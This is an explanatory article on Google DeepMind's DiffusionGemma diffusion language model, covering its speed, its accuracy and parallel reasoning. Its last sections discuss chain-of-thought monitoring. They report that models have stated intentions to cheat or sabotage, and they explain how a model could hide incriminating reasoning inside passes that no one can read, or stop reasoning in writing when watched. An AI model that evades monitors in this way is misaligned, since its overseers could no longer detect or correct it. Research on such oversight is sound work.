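It does far more computation to reach that speed. Twelve passes over 256 positions are 3,072 position-computations for 256 tokens, or 12 per token, while Gemma 4 needs one. (This figure is calculated from the published average, not measured, and including the storing pass would make it 13.) The speedup comes from using capacity that would otherwise sit idle.

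In the implementation that vLLM's *DiffusionGemma* (2026) describes, the text also arrives in bursts, because the serving program releases a canvas only when it is finished. At 12 passes, the first words appear after about 0.16 seconds. Gemma 4 would have written about 33 tokens by then, so very short replies lose much of the speed advantage.

### When the advantage shrinks

DiffusionGemma's mixture-of-experts design slows each pass. In each expert layer, a position uses eight of 128 sub-networks, or experts, plus one that all positions share. Gemma 4 reads eight for its single token, but the 256 positions of a canvas use about 84 different ones between them, and this part of the pass takes 4.3 times as long. If experts were assigned at random, a canvas would use practically all 128. In a dense model, every position uses all the parameters, so a wider pass reads no extra ones, and Google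 DeepMind estimates that this part would take less than twice as long. Attention takes about four times as long as in Gemma 4. Choosing the tokens takes 3.06 milliseconds instead of 0.56, because the program computes a distribution for all 256 positions.

Serving many users at once shrinks the speed gain further. An autoregressive server can process 32 requests in one pass, reading the shared parameters once and generating one token for each user. This already uses computing units that would otherwise be idle. With 32 requests, DiffusionGemma computes 8,192 positions in each pass, and the extra computation now adds time.

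In Google DeepMind's test, with prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 1,024, autoregressive Gemma 4 began to produce more total text than DiffusionGemma at around 32 simultaneous requests. The team had not optimised DiffusionGemma for large batches, so that threshold could change. Even so, Google warned at launch that the model can raise costs on busy cloud servers, according to The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*.

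Long contexts, however, may favor DiffusionGemma. Each user's request has its own stored keys and values, so a server cannot read them once for many users as it can with the parameters. DiffusionGemma reads them about a twentieth as often per token as a token-by-token model does. Google DeepMind expects this to help with agents that carry long histories, but it has not tested the model under realistic traffic.

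Speed also depends on the hardware. NVIDIA reports speeds of up to 1,000 tokens per second on an H100 but only up to 150 on the DGX Spark, a small desktop machine. Solmaz ran four sessions at once on the Spark and measured about 264 tokens per second in total, or 66 per session. Google also expects a smaller advantage on computers whose processors share one memory, such as Apple's.

### Speculative decoding

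Autoregressive models can also use the idle capacity. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model called a drafter proposes the next few tokens, typically eight. The large model then checks the whole draft in one pass, the same way it processes text during training.

The standard acceptance rule leaves the large model's output distribution unchanged. If the drafter gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the program accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q). If it accepts the whole draft, the large-model pass that checked the draft also supplies one more token.

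Suppose the drafter assigns "mat" a probability of 0.8 and "drawer" 0.2, while the large model assigns them 0.6 and 0.4. The program accepts "mat" three times out of four, so "mat" appears 60% of the time. It replaces the rejected 20% with "drawer", which rises from 20% to 40%. These probabilities match the large model's exactly, so a poor drafter slows generation but doesn't reduce quality. DiffusionGemma's sampler has no such guarantee.

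The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* cites three to six tokens per pass for the best speculative methods when they draft eight tokens at a time. The baseline for DiffusionGemma's fivefold lead, Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction (Google's version of the technique), averaged only 1.40 tokens per pass and 303 tokens per second. That speed is 49% above plain Gemma 4's, more than 1.40 tokens per pass can explain, so speed and tokens per pass were probably measured on different texts. vLLM reports 1,008 tokens per second for DiffusionGemma on an H100, about 2.6 times the speed of a multi-token baseline, which implies that the baseline ran at about 390.

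A better drafter could narrow the gap considerably. At three to six tokens per pass, Gemma 4 could reach at most about 610 to 1,220 tokens per second, and the time spent on drafting and on the extra experts needed for checking would lower that speed. DiffusionGemma would probably still be faster for a single user, but by much less than a factor of five.

A drafter that writes one token at a time slows down as it gets larger and better, while one that predicts tokens in parallel has more of its later tokens rejected. Some newer systems use a diffusion model to write the draft and an autoregressive model to check it. DiffusionGemma could do both, since it can still write from left to right with the same weights.

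### Accuracy against Gemma 4

The table gives the scores with thinking mode on. The third column shows DiffusionGemma's own weights writing one token at a time.

| Benchmark | DiffusionGemma | Same weights, left to right | Gemma 4 | Loss against Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (images and text) | 54.3 | 63.3 | 73.8 | 19.5 |
| AIME 2026 (contest mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 19.2 |
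| BigBench EH (hard mixed reasoning) | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 17.2 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service with tools) | 28.1 | 33.8 | 43.0 | 14.9 |
| Tau2 Retail | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 | 14.0 |
| Putnam (university contest mathematics) | 67.4 | 74.7 | 81.0 | 13.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 9.1 |
| LBPP (programming) | 81.0 | 86.3 | 89.5 | 8.5 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 84.8 | 87.9 | 92.9 | 8.1 |
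| LiveCodeBench-v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 8.0 |
| Tau2 Airline | 69.0 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 7.0 |
| HiddenMath (private to Google) | 80.6 | 85.4 | 87.2 | 6.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 77.6 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 5.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in several languages) | 81.5 | 82.2 | 86.3 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 94.5 | 98.2 | 98.8 | 4.3 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 46.0 | 47.7 | 50.2 | 4.2 |
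| Natural2Code (private to Google) | 94.0 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 2.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 97.4 | 97.2 | 98.7 | 1.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 0.4 |
| Codeforces (contest rating) | 1429 | 1569 | 1718 | 289 |

DiffusionGemma's smallest losses are mostly on tests where Gemma 4 scores close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a difference. On AIME, DiffusionGemma gets 31% of the problems wrong, compared with 12% for Gemma 4. Part of the loss on MMMU-Pro comes from the missing closing tags.

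When the retrained model generates text left to right, it loses 4.3 points on average instead of 8.8, so about half of the loss seems to come from the retraining and half from generating in parallel. This split is uncertain because the model also writes about 30% more tokens when it generates left to right, and some of the recovered accuracy may come from the longer reasoning. Google DeepMind lists causes of the loss including the short retraining, the lack of diffusion training from scratch and the choice to optimise for very few passes.

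Speed in tokens per second also doesn't show how long an answer takes, because models write answers of different lengths. The times in the next table are each model's average output length divided by its average speed. The scores are unweighted averages over the seven benchmarks that Google DeepMind used for its speed comparison.

| Model and mode | Average score | Tokens per answer | Tokens per second | Seconds per answer |
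|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, thinking off | 72.6 | 829 | 1,512 | 0.5 |
| DiffusionGemma, thinking on | 80.8 | 4,001 | 1,479 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 4, thinking off | 83.9 | 1,816 | 303 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 4, thinking on | 89.3 | 7,207 | 303 | 23.8 |
| Mercury 2, medium effort | 81.4 | 1,222 | 547 | 2.2 |
| Mercury 2, high effort | 86.4 | 3,882 | 600 | 6.5 |

With thinking on in both models, DiffusionGemma finishes almost nine times sooner than Gemma 4 but scores 8.5 points lower. A user who could accept that loss could also switch off Gemma 4's thinking mode. On six of the seven benchmarks, Gemma 4 without thinking still beats DiffusionGemma with thinking. It takes a little over twice as long. At similar accuracy, DiffusionGemma's speed advantage is therefore closer to a factor of two than to five or nine.

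Smaller autoregressive models are another alternative. In Google's launch chart, as The Decoder describes it, Gemma 4 models with 12, 26 and 31 billion parameters ran at 190 to 440 tokens per second and averaged between 75% and 83% across GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. DiffusionGemma averaged about 71%.

### Why Google's two speed figures differ

When Google launched DiffusionGemma in June 2026, it reported a speed of 1,107 tokens per second on an H100. The later technical report gives an average of 1,479, which it rounds to 1,500. Both sources list Gemma 4 at 303 tokens per second, so DiffusionGemma's reported speed rose from 3.7 to 4.9 times Gemma 4's.

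The choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference. The launch chart, which shows DiffusionGemma at about 1,100 tokens per second, took its accuracy scores from GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. If the speed was measured on the same two tests, the model runs relatively slowly on them. The technical report lists speeds of 1,208 and 1,278 tokens per second, an average of 1,243. That would account for 236 of the 372 tokens per second between the two figures. The rest may reflect faster software, though Google hasn't explained the difference.

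The model's speed varies with the task, so a single headline figure is a poor guide to its speed in a particular use. Hard tasks need more passes per canvas, and their longer contexts make each pass slower. On GSM8K, with answers of about 900 tokens, the model averages 23.2 tokens per pass at roughly 12 milliseconds each, or 1,866 tokens per second. On Codeforces, with answers of about 11,600 tokens, it averages 15.1 tokens per pass at 16 milliseconds each, or 951 tokens per second.

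vLLM's launch test, which its developers ran and published together with Google DeepMind, also gives 1,288 tokens per second on an H200. This chip has the same computing power as the H100 but faster memory, so a gain of 28% suggests that reading from memory still limits DiffusionGemma to some extent when it serves one user. Outside measurements on an H100 are scarcer. On an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, the benchmark notes *DiffusionGemma-26B-A4B-it-AWQ-INT4 / vLLM / RTX 4090* record about 525 to 575 tokens per second for a compressed version of the model.

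### Mercury 2, 2.5 and 3

The outside measurements of Mercury 2 in the table come from a competitor, Google DeepMind, which timed the model through its public interface. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* claims a speed advantage of about 2.5 times over Mercury 2. But nobody outside Inception knows which processors served those requests or how many other users shared them, so the claim compares the speed of an online service with the speed of a model on a particular chip.

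Mercury 2 at high effort scores higher than DiffusionGemma on 13 of the 16 benchmarks they share and ties on one. It beats Gemma 4 only on three contest-style benchmarks, AIME, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces. At medium effort, it is slightly more accurate than DiffusionGemma with thinking on. It also finishes sooner because its answers are much shorter, even though it generates fewer than half as many tokens per second.

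Google DeepMind's scores for rival models may be too low. It reports 45.0% on GSM8K for the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1, whereas Chen and colleagues measured 92.6% for the far smaller LLaDA-2.0-mini. The low score is more likely due to a fault in the test setup than to a weak model, and similar problems could have lowered some of Mercury 2's scores. Diffusion models can also be slow. In the same comparison, Nemotron Diffusion, a 14-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, averaged 1.79 tokens per pass and 49 tokens per second on an H100, a quarter of plain Gemma 4's speed. It ran at 16-bit precision, but Google DeepMind estimates that eight-bit precision would at most double its speed.

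For the two newer models, the speeds and comparisons are the company's own claims. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, from September 2026, gives a speed of 1,107 tokens per second on Nvidia processors, the same figure Google gave for DiffusionGemma at launch. It claims a 40% increase in "intelligence" over Mercury 2 and places the model level with GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, which it calls cost-optimised.

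Inception claims that Mercury 3 generates 1,068 tokens per second, four to eight times as fast as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which would put those two at roughly 130 to 270. It also says that Mercury 3 is as fast as the first Mercury, despite being more than 40 times larger. On the same hardware, a pass that read all the parameters would take about 40 times as long. Inception must therefore use only part of the network for each token, spread the model over more processors or make fewer passes, but it has not disclosed which.

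The day after the release, Constantin reported that no outside group had published a test of Mercury 3. Inception quotes customers who tried it early, including the web-agent company TinyFish AI, which reports that Mercury 3 completed half of 50 live web-navigation tasks, "significantly more than GPT-6.1-Sol". With only 50 tasks, that result has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, and the quotation doesn't include GPT-6.1-Sol's score.

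That customer test is an exception. Inception's headline comparison is with Luna and Haiku, which rank below their makers' strongest models. Inception's chief executive, Stefano Ermon, calls Mercury 3 "comparable to the Luna and Haiku models", but much faster. So even by Inception's account, the most capable diffusion model has caught up with the fast tier of autoregressive models but not the top tier.

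## Does parallel generation help with reasoning?

Diffusion models trail the strongest autoregressive models on general benchmarks, but they could still have an advantage on some kinds of problems. Theory supports this for problems that divide into parts a model can work on separately. Small diffusion models have also beaten autoregressive models many times their size on some puzzles, although the autoregressive models usually had to answer without reasoning first. There is much less evidence of an advantage for general-purpose diffusion models.

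### Ten rounds instead of 1,024

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model has to find the parity of 1,024 bits and writes down every intermediate result. An autoregressive model can keep a running parity and update it once per bit, which takes 1,024 steps. A model that writes in parallel can pair up neighbouring bits and write the parity of all 512 pairs in one round. It then combines those results into 256, then 128, and so on, until the tenth round leaves a single bit. Both methods do about the same total work, but the parallel one takes about a hundredth as many steps.

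Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, prove that such a shortcut exists for every regular language. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading each symbol once. Parity, for example, needs two states, odd and even. For an input of length N, an idealised masked diffusion model needs about log N denoising steps and a number of output positions proportional to N.

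The result also applies to tracking five objects through a list of shuffles, the task on which small transformers fell to chance accuracy without a chain of thought. A model can combine shuffles three and four into one without knowing where the first two left the objects. It can therefore combine all the pairs in parallel, halving the list each round, and finish 1,024 shuffles in roughly ten rounds. Complexity theorists widely believe that constant-depth circuits with majority gates cannot solve this task. If that is true, a chain of thought with only about log N tokens is too short for it.

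These results apply as inputs grow without limit. A network with several dozen layers can fit the ten rounds of pairing needed for 1,024 bits into one pass, so in principle an autoregressive model could also handle that input without a chain of thought. The advantage is guaranteed only when the input needs more rounds than the layers can perform in one pass.

### Denoising as a loop

The proofs rely on a comparison with looped transformers. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times and feeds the vectors from one round into the next, which adds depth without adding parameters. A padded looped transformer also has blank positions after the input, where it can store intermediate results. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that padding controls how much the model can store in parallel, while looping controls how many times it can refine those results.

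In a masked diffusion model, the blanks act as the padding and the denoising steps act as the loops. Svete and Sabharwal prove that the two designs can solve the same problems in the same number of rounds. The diffusion model needs somewhat more positions, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input length, because a token passes on less information than a vector. The match yields a general account of what more denoising steps buy, as long as the number of positions is at most polynomial in N:

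| Denoising steps for an input of length N | Problems an idealised masked diffusion model can solve |
|---|---|
| A fixed number | AC⁰, the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve without majority gates |
| A fixed power of log N | Taken over all such powers, NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly |
| A fixed power of N | Every problem solvable in polynomial time, as with a chain of thought of polynomial length |

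The last row holds because a diffusion model can simulate a chain of thought by placing one token per step. A chain of T tokens needs up to T + (N + T)² positions, because bidirectional attention has to simulate causal attention. That is about 4.2 million positions when N and T are both 1,024. A diffusion model that uses causal attention doesn't need the extra positions.

The proofs assume that numbers inside the network have a fixed precision, while the size of its vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length. They also assume that one transformer, the planner, chooses which positions to fill or reopen, and another predicts the tokens, both without error. The position encodings supply some arithmetic results, such as quotients, that the network could not compute itself. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would produce them, and Svete and Sabharwal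 suspect that this kind of planning would be hard for transformers to learn.

The planner is essential. Svete and Sabharwal prove that if the positions are chosen at random and the network predicts every blank perfectly, the model can solve only what a single pass can. Random order sometimes puts the final answer first, so a network that is always right must be able to give the answer without any intermediate results. The additional power comes from leaving hard positions blank until easier ones are filled.

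### Problems that resist splitting

Some problems appear to have no such shortcut. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of polynomial width can solve it in a depth that grows only as a power of log N, where N is the input size. Their standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a logic circuit given its diagram and inputs. The obvious method evaluates the gates in order, since each gate may need the results of earlier ones.

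Some problems that look like long chains of dependent steps can still be solved in parallel. Running parity looks like a chain of 1,024 steps, but combining steps in pairs shortens it to ten. This works because the effect of any stretch of input has a short description, such as one bit for parity or one of 120 arrangements for shuffling five objects. In an arbitrary circuit, later gates may depend on hundreds of earlier values. A table covering every combination of just 100 such values would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, so a solver can't prepare the later half before it has finished the earlier half.

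Linear programming, which maximises a quantity under linear constraints, belongs to the same group as circuit evaluation. If NC is smaller than the class of polynomial-time problems, as most theorists believe, parallel generation cannot solve these problems in a few rounds. Svete and Sabharwal conclude that ordinary autoregressive models solve them more efficiently because such models can reuse stored keys and values.

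Liu and colleagues argue that mathematical question answering is also inherently serial. The calculations in a school problem form a graph in which each result feeds later ones, much like a circuit. They also cite tests on four mathematics benchmarks in which longer chains of reasoning beat majority votes over several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. They acknowledge, however, that their definition concerns the hardest cases of a problem and that many actual questions may be easier to split. Even when the calculations must be done in order, a parallel model can use fewer passes to write the words between them.

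Liu and colleagues also prove that a diffusion model built on a constant-depth network cannot solve inherently serial problems, even with infinitely many denoising steps. This seems to contradict Svete and Sabharwal, but the theorem covers a model that denoises an answer of fixed size and has learned the denoising task almost perfectly. For such a model, extra steps only refine a prediction the network could already make. The theorem does not apply when the output grows with the problem, as a written chain of thought does. Together, the two papers suggest that repeatedly refining an answer does not substitute for writing down intermediate results.

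### Fluent text and fully correct text

Reasoning also requires a standard of accuracy that fluent prose does not. If each token is right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a text of 1,000 tokens will read well but will be free of errors only 37% of the time. Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, measure the two standards separately for a model p and a target language q:

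token error rate = 2^E[−log₂ p(x) / |x|], averaged over texts x from q

sequence error rate = 1 − Σ p(x), summed over all texts x that are possible in q

The token error rate is the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts each token on average. The sequence error rate is the probability that the model writes a text the target language does not allow, even if only one token is wrong.

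Feng and colleagues prove that when each token in a language depends only on the previous n − 1 tokens, a masked model can come close to the best token error rate in a number of steps that does not depend on the text's length. But *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) points out that this number of steps grows at least as fast as (n − 1)4ⁿ and can far exceed the number of tokens.

The sequence error rate, by contrast, can stay high unless the number of steps grows at least in proportion to the text's length. Feng and colleagues show this with a constructed language of 16 symbols. Below a certain number of steps per token, more than half of the model's texts contain an error, however well the network has learned the language, because the small risk of conflict between tokens drawn in the same pass adds up over a long text.

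In experiments on artificial languages with texts of up to 512 tokens, masked models needed about 64 steps to come close to the perplexity of autoregressive models, and ran 1.57 times as fast. But even at 2,048 steps they made some sequence errors, while the autoregressive models made none. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a masked model with 1.1 billion parameters fell sharply when it used fewer steps than tokens.

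Feng and colleagues conclude that diffusion is no more efficient where the whole sequence has to be right, but they prove only that the number of passes must grow in proportion to the text's length. That is also true of a model that always places 20 tokens per pass, which makes only a twentieth as many passes as an autoregressive model. Their conclusion also depends on each diffusion pass taking more computation because the model can't store keys and values, but block designs now store them for finished text. They also assume in the proof that the program fills positions at random, whereas current programs wait until the network is confident.

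### Countdown and the cost of an early mistake

*Beyond Autoregression*, by Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024), did much to raise interest in diffusion for planning. Their main task was Countdown, with three, four or five given numbers. They trained small models from scratch on 500,000 problems and fine-tuned larger LLaMA models on the same data. Their masked diffusion method, MGDM, gives extra weight in training to tokens that are hard for the network to predict.

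| Model | Parameters | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, from scratch | 85 million | 95.9% | 45.8% | 5.1% |
| Autoregressive, trained on records of searches | 250 million | – | 54.2% | – |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned | 13 billion | 96.5% | 51.1% | 7.4% |
| MGDM | 6 million | 98.1% | 52.0% | 27.0% |
| MGDM | 85 million | 99.5% | 91.5% | 46.6% |

Given 16, 4, 40 and 51 and the target 87, one autoregressive model wrote 51 − 40 = 11, then 16 × 4 = 64, then 11 + 64 = 87. The first two equations are correct, but they leave no way to reach 87, so the model wrote a false last equation. A correct solution is 16 / 4 = 4, 40 + 51 = 91, 91 − 4 = 87. On problems with four numbers, the model miscalculated 0.2% of first equations, 7.2% of second equations and 48.9% of last ones.

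Much of MGDM's advantage must come from its training rather than from being able to settle the last equation before the first. It still scored 75% on four-number problems when it wrote the whole solution in a single pass, where it could not choose an order, and it ran about ten times as fast as the autoregressive model. Masked training includes practice at predicting an equation from later ones, which left-to-right training lacks.

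Results on a simpler task support this. The models had to find a path through a small graph with one misleading branch. Trained on 50,000 examples, a diffusion model of about 6 million parameters solved every case. An autoregressive model of the same size succeeded only when the right turn was obvious within a step or so, and enlarging it to 1.5 billion parameters didn't fix this. A fine-tuned LLaMA with 7 billion parameters solved every case, so some autoregressive models can do the task.

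Most of the baselines had to write a finished solution at once, without first trying and rejecting other combinations. The exception was the model trained on records of searches. It beat the ordinary model by only 8 points, but its search records could run to 60,000 tokens for problems with five numbers. Ye and colleagues also compared MGDM with GPT-4 on the Game of 24, a version of Countdown with a fixed target. GPT-4 scored 4% with a chain of thought and 74% with a program that searched over its partial solutions, against 76% for MGDM. But MGDM had trained on hundreds of thousands of similar problems, while GPT-4 was given five examples in its prompt. GPT-4 also predates models trained to reason at length, so its 4% is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

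### Choosing which square to fill

On Sudoku, Ye and colleagues' 6-million-parameter diffusion model solved every test puzzle, while a fine-tuned LLaMA with 13 billion parameters solved 32.9%. The autoregressive models had to write the 81 digits in order from the top left corner, even when another square would have been a better place to start. If the first empty square depends on squares further down, the network has to work those out in a single forward pass.

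In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested how much the order matters by comparing three ways to choose the next square in harder puzzles: at random, by the highest probability, and by the largest gap between the two most likely digits. The gap is a better guide when two digits compete. Suppose the top two digits have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 in one square, and 0.45 and 0.10 in another. Choosing by highest probability selects the first square, where the digit is almost a coin toss, while choosing by gap selects the second, which is safer.

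The autoregressive baselines included one that had learned a suitable order for each puzzle from worked examples. The tests also included Zebra puzzles, in which a solver matches people with attributes from a list of clues.

| Model and order | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, fixed order | 9.7% | – | 80.3% |
| Autoregressive, trained on a good order | 87.2% | 32.6% | 91.2% |
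| Diffusion, random order | 6.9% | 3.6% | 76.9% |
| Diffusion, highest probability | 18.5% | 9.4% | 98.5% |
| Diffusion, largest gap | 89.5% | 49.9% | 98.3% |

The autoregressive models had 42 million parameters. The diffusion models had 6 million for Sudoku and 19 million for Zebra.

On ordinary Sudoku, the order of filling in cells explains nearly all of the difference between the models. A good order raised the autoregressive model's accuracy by 77 points and the diffusion model's by 83, leaving them two points apart. The diffusion model had the advantage of finding the order from its own probabilities, without examples of it. Its lead was larger on harder puzzles, which require backtracking or strategies absent from the training data. Kim and colleagues think the diffusion model learned more about the puzzle itself by practicing on many patterns of blanks.

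These scores measure accuracy, so they don't show that filling several squares at once helps. They also don't include an autoregressive model that can list the candidates for each square, try one, and cross it out if it fails, as a current reasoning model would.

The 6-million-parameter model that chooses by highest probability scored 100% on Ye and colleagues' puzzles but 18.5% on these. Kim and colleagues infer that the earlier set was much easier, so a perfect Sudoku score means little unless we know which puzzles were tested.

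### From specialists to general models

A network trained on one puzzle may succeed because of that narrow training. General diffusion models have shown a much smaller advantage. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, LLaDA solved few of the 4×4 Sudokus, even after they trained it on the task.

*LaDiR* (2025) applies diffusion to vectors that represent reasoning steps. On four-number Countdown, it reports a score more than 25% above that of a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter LLaMA and more than 20% above that of a fine-tuned LLaDA of the same size. This suggests that LLaDA was only slightly ahead of LLaMA, whereas Ye and colleagues' small diffusion model scored twice as high as its autoregressive counterpart. DiffusionGemma was usually more accurate when it wrote from left to right, although none of its benchmarks is a puzzle like Countdown.

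Whether parallel generation helps seems to depend on the structure of the task. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) describes diffusion models that first receive a short plan from an autoregressive model. The plans helped most on problems with several dependent steps, but they lowered performance on 4×4 Sudoku. A plan such as "use elimination strategy" was too vague to help, and a list of every constraint used up space. This fits the theory, since a Sudoku solver has to satisfy many constraints at once and has no natural sequence of steps to follow.

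Countdown is still a common test. *Breaking Diffusion* (October 2026) uses Ye and colleagues' data to evaluate a model that refines complete drafts, and compares it with MGDM and three other diffusion models of the same size. Such comparisons help researchers choose between diffusion methods, but a better score on one arithmetic game may not carry over to general reasoning.

Diffusion also seems well suited to filling gaps in code and recalling text in reverse, because in both tasks the useful context lies to the right of the missing text. Nie and colleagues reported that LLaDA beat GPT-4o at supplying the preceding line of a poem. However, reverse recall mainly tests whether a model can retrieve what it has memorised. Autoregressive models can also learn to fill gaps by training on text with the missing passage moved to the end, which Ye and colleagues list among the remedies for left-to-right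 generation.

### Diffusion proposes, an autoregressive model judges

A hybrid could use parallel generation where it helps and leave the rest to an autoregressive model. In *Diffuse Thinking* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a diffusion model generates several candidates for the next step of a solution. An autoregressive model takes them all as input, picks one and writes an explanation for the choice. The program adds that step to the solution and repeats the process until the problem is solved. This split makes sense because an autoregressive model can process a long list of candidates in one pass, even though it generates text slowly.

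Shao and colleagues compared two diffusion models with three autoregressive ones as proposers, using Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) as the judge throughout. The tests were the Game of 24, three-city trip planning, GPQA and ARC-C (school science questions). The table gives accuracy, with problems solved or attempted per minute in brackets.

| Proposer | Game of 24 | Trip planning | GPQA | ARC-C |
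|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12% (0.30) | 4% (0.23) | 32% (0.13) | 80% (0.49) |
| Mistral 7B | 8% (0.41) | 7% (0.18) | 33% (0.19) | 81% (0.57) |
| DeepSeek 7B | 12% (0.36) | 11% (0.25) | 33% (0.38) | 82% (0.53) |
| LLaDA 8B | 12% (0.48) | 16% (0.35) | 33% (0.56) | 82% (1.05) |
| Dream 7B | 13% (0.45) | 29% (0.40) | 37% (0.46) | 83% (0.59) |

The diffusion proposers were faster in every test, but accuracy improved substantially only in trip planning, where an itinerary has to satisfy several constraints at once, like a Sudoku. On the Game of 24, at least one of LLaDA's five proposals for a single step was right 16.5% of the time, against 15% for Llama 3 8B, and LLaDA took 2.2 seconds to Llama's 6.4. Accuracy rose with the number of proposals up to about eight, then levelled off.

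Fine-tuning the diffusion model on single steps raised accuracy from 13% to 21% on the Game of 24 and from 83% to 87% on ARC-C. The preprint's text swaps the two tests' figures, apparently by mistake, since the unmodified models scored about 13% on the Game of 24 and 83% on ARC-C. Ye and colleagues' specialist model scored far higher on the Game of 24, at 76%, although on a different set of problems.

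The main comparison doesn't test the 70-billion-parameter judge alone, so it doesn't show whether adding a proposer helps. The autoregressive proposers are also older models that were not trained for long reasoning. In the conference version, Shao and colleagues (2026) claim more cautiously that the hybrid is more efficient, with "competitive or superior" accuracy.

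## Why does the generation method matter for overseeing AI reasoning?

One way to check a reasoning model is to read its chain of thought. This works partly because an ordinary transformer cannot reason for long without writing some of its reasoning down. A diffusion model makes many passes over a block of text before the text is final, so it might do more reasoning that nobody can read. How much more depends on what information carries over from one pass to the next, and researchers disagree about which of these intermediate states count as readable.

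### Why long reasoning has to appear in the text

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags suspicious cases. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or send it to a person for review. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for such monitors and notes that models often state their intentions openly when they cheat on a task or obey instructions planted on a website, sometimes even writing "Let's sabotage". One likely reason is that developers mostly reward reasoning models for the final answer and not for the chain of thought, so the reasoning can contain intentions that training would remove from the answer.

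The central argument builds on the limited depth of a single pass through the model. In an autoregressive transformer, information gets from a higher layer back to a lower one only as a written token. Reasoning that takes more successive steps than one pass can hold therefore has to go through the chain of thought at some point.

This shows that the text contains information the model needs, but not that people can understand it, since a model could in principle use words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues expect the text to be understandable because a model that has learned to predict human writing in pretraining tends to use words as people do. They call the combination of these two claims the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand that chain of thought.

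The property requires only some of the reasoning to appear in the text, so a model could write out the harmless part of a plan and work out the incriminating part inside its passes, if that part is short enough. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks. As models learn to do more in a single pass, fewer tasks will require them to write anything down. The text can also become harder to read, because reinforcement learning favours whatever tokens lead to the right answer, whether or not people can follow them.

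Korbak and colleagues also distinguish between a model's need to reason in writing and its habit of doing so, and they do not know how much each has contributed to the success of monitoring so far. A model could lose the habit, for instance if it learns that someone reads its reasoning. The need is harder to lose because it comes from the architecture, but a new architecture can remove it. DiffusionGemma raises this concern because each of its denoising steps passes 256 tokens and 256 vectors to the next, whereas each pass of an ordinary model adds one token.

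### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies the argument using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable state. A model with greater opaque serial depth can take more successive steps without writing anything down.

To measure length, they describe the network as a circuit of simple operations. Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one step, as does applying a function to a single number. Operations that can run in parallel count together as one step. Adding up n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because they can be added in pairs, as in the parity calculation.

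A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has a depth of at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The first hidden layer takes two steps, one to multiply the input by its weights and one to apply an activation function. The second takes four steps, one to multiply, two to add up four products, and one to apply the activation function. The output takes three steps, one to multiply and two to add.

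The general definition has two parts:

depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits that compute f, of the longest path through the circuit

opaque serial depth = the maximum of depth(f_u) over all readable states u

The function f_u computes the state u from the readable states before it. Taking the minimum means that the result does not depend on how engineers wrote the code. The circuit's size must grow at most polynomially with the number of parameters, because otherwise a gigantic table of inputs and outputs could replace almost any long computation. Nobody can search every circuit for the shallowest one, so researchers get an upper bound by calculating the depth of one circuit that they know computes the function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program to do this calculation, and its bounds for four Gemma 3 models were about 28% higher than the ones they worked out by hand.

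In an ordinary autoregressive model, every token is readable, so the longest opaque chain of computation is a single pass through the network. Its depth grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens in the context and D the length of the vectors. For Gemma 3 1B, the hand-calculated bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, so doubling the context adds eight serial steps. A model that reasons in unreadable vectors runs the whole network again for each vector, which multiplies the depth by the number of reasoning steps.

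For text diffusion, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the tokens produced in each denoising step as readable, so the depth is again that of one pass. They reason that these models are usually trained to recover ordinary text in a single step, so the output of every step is an attempt at ordinary text. The argument would be weaker if training ran several steps before scoring the result, because it would then also shape the intermediate outputs to be useful to later steps.

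### DiffusionGemma's two figures

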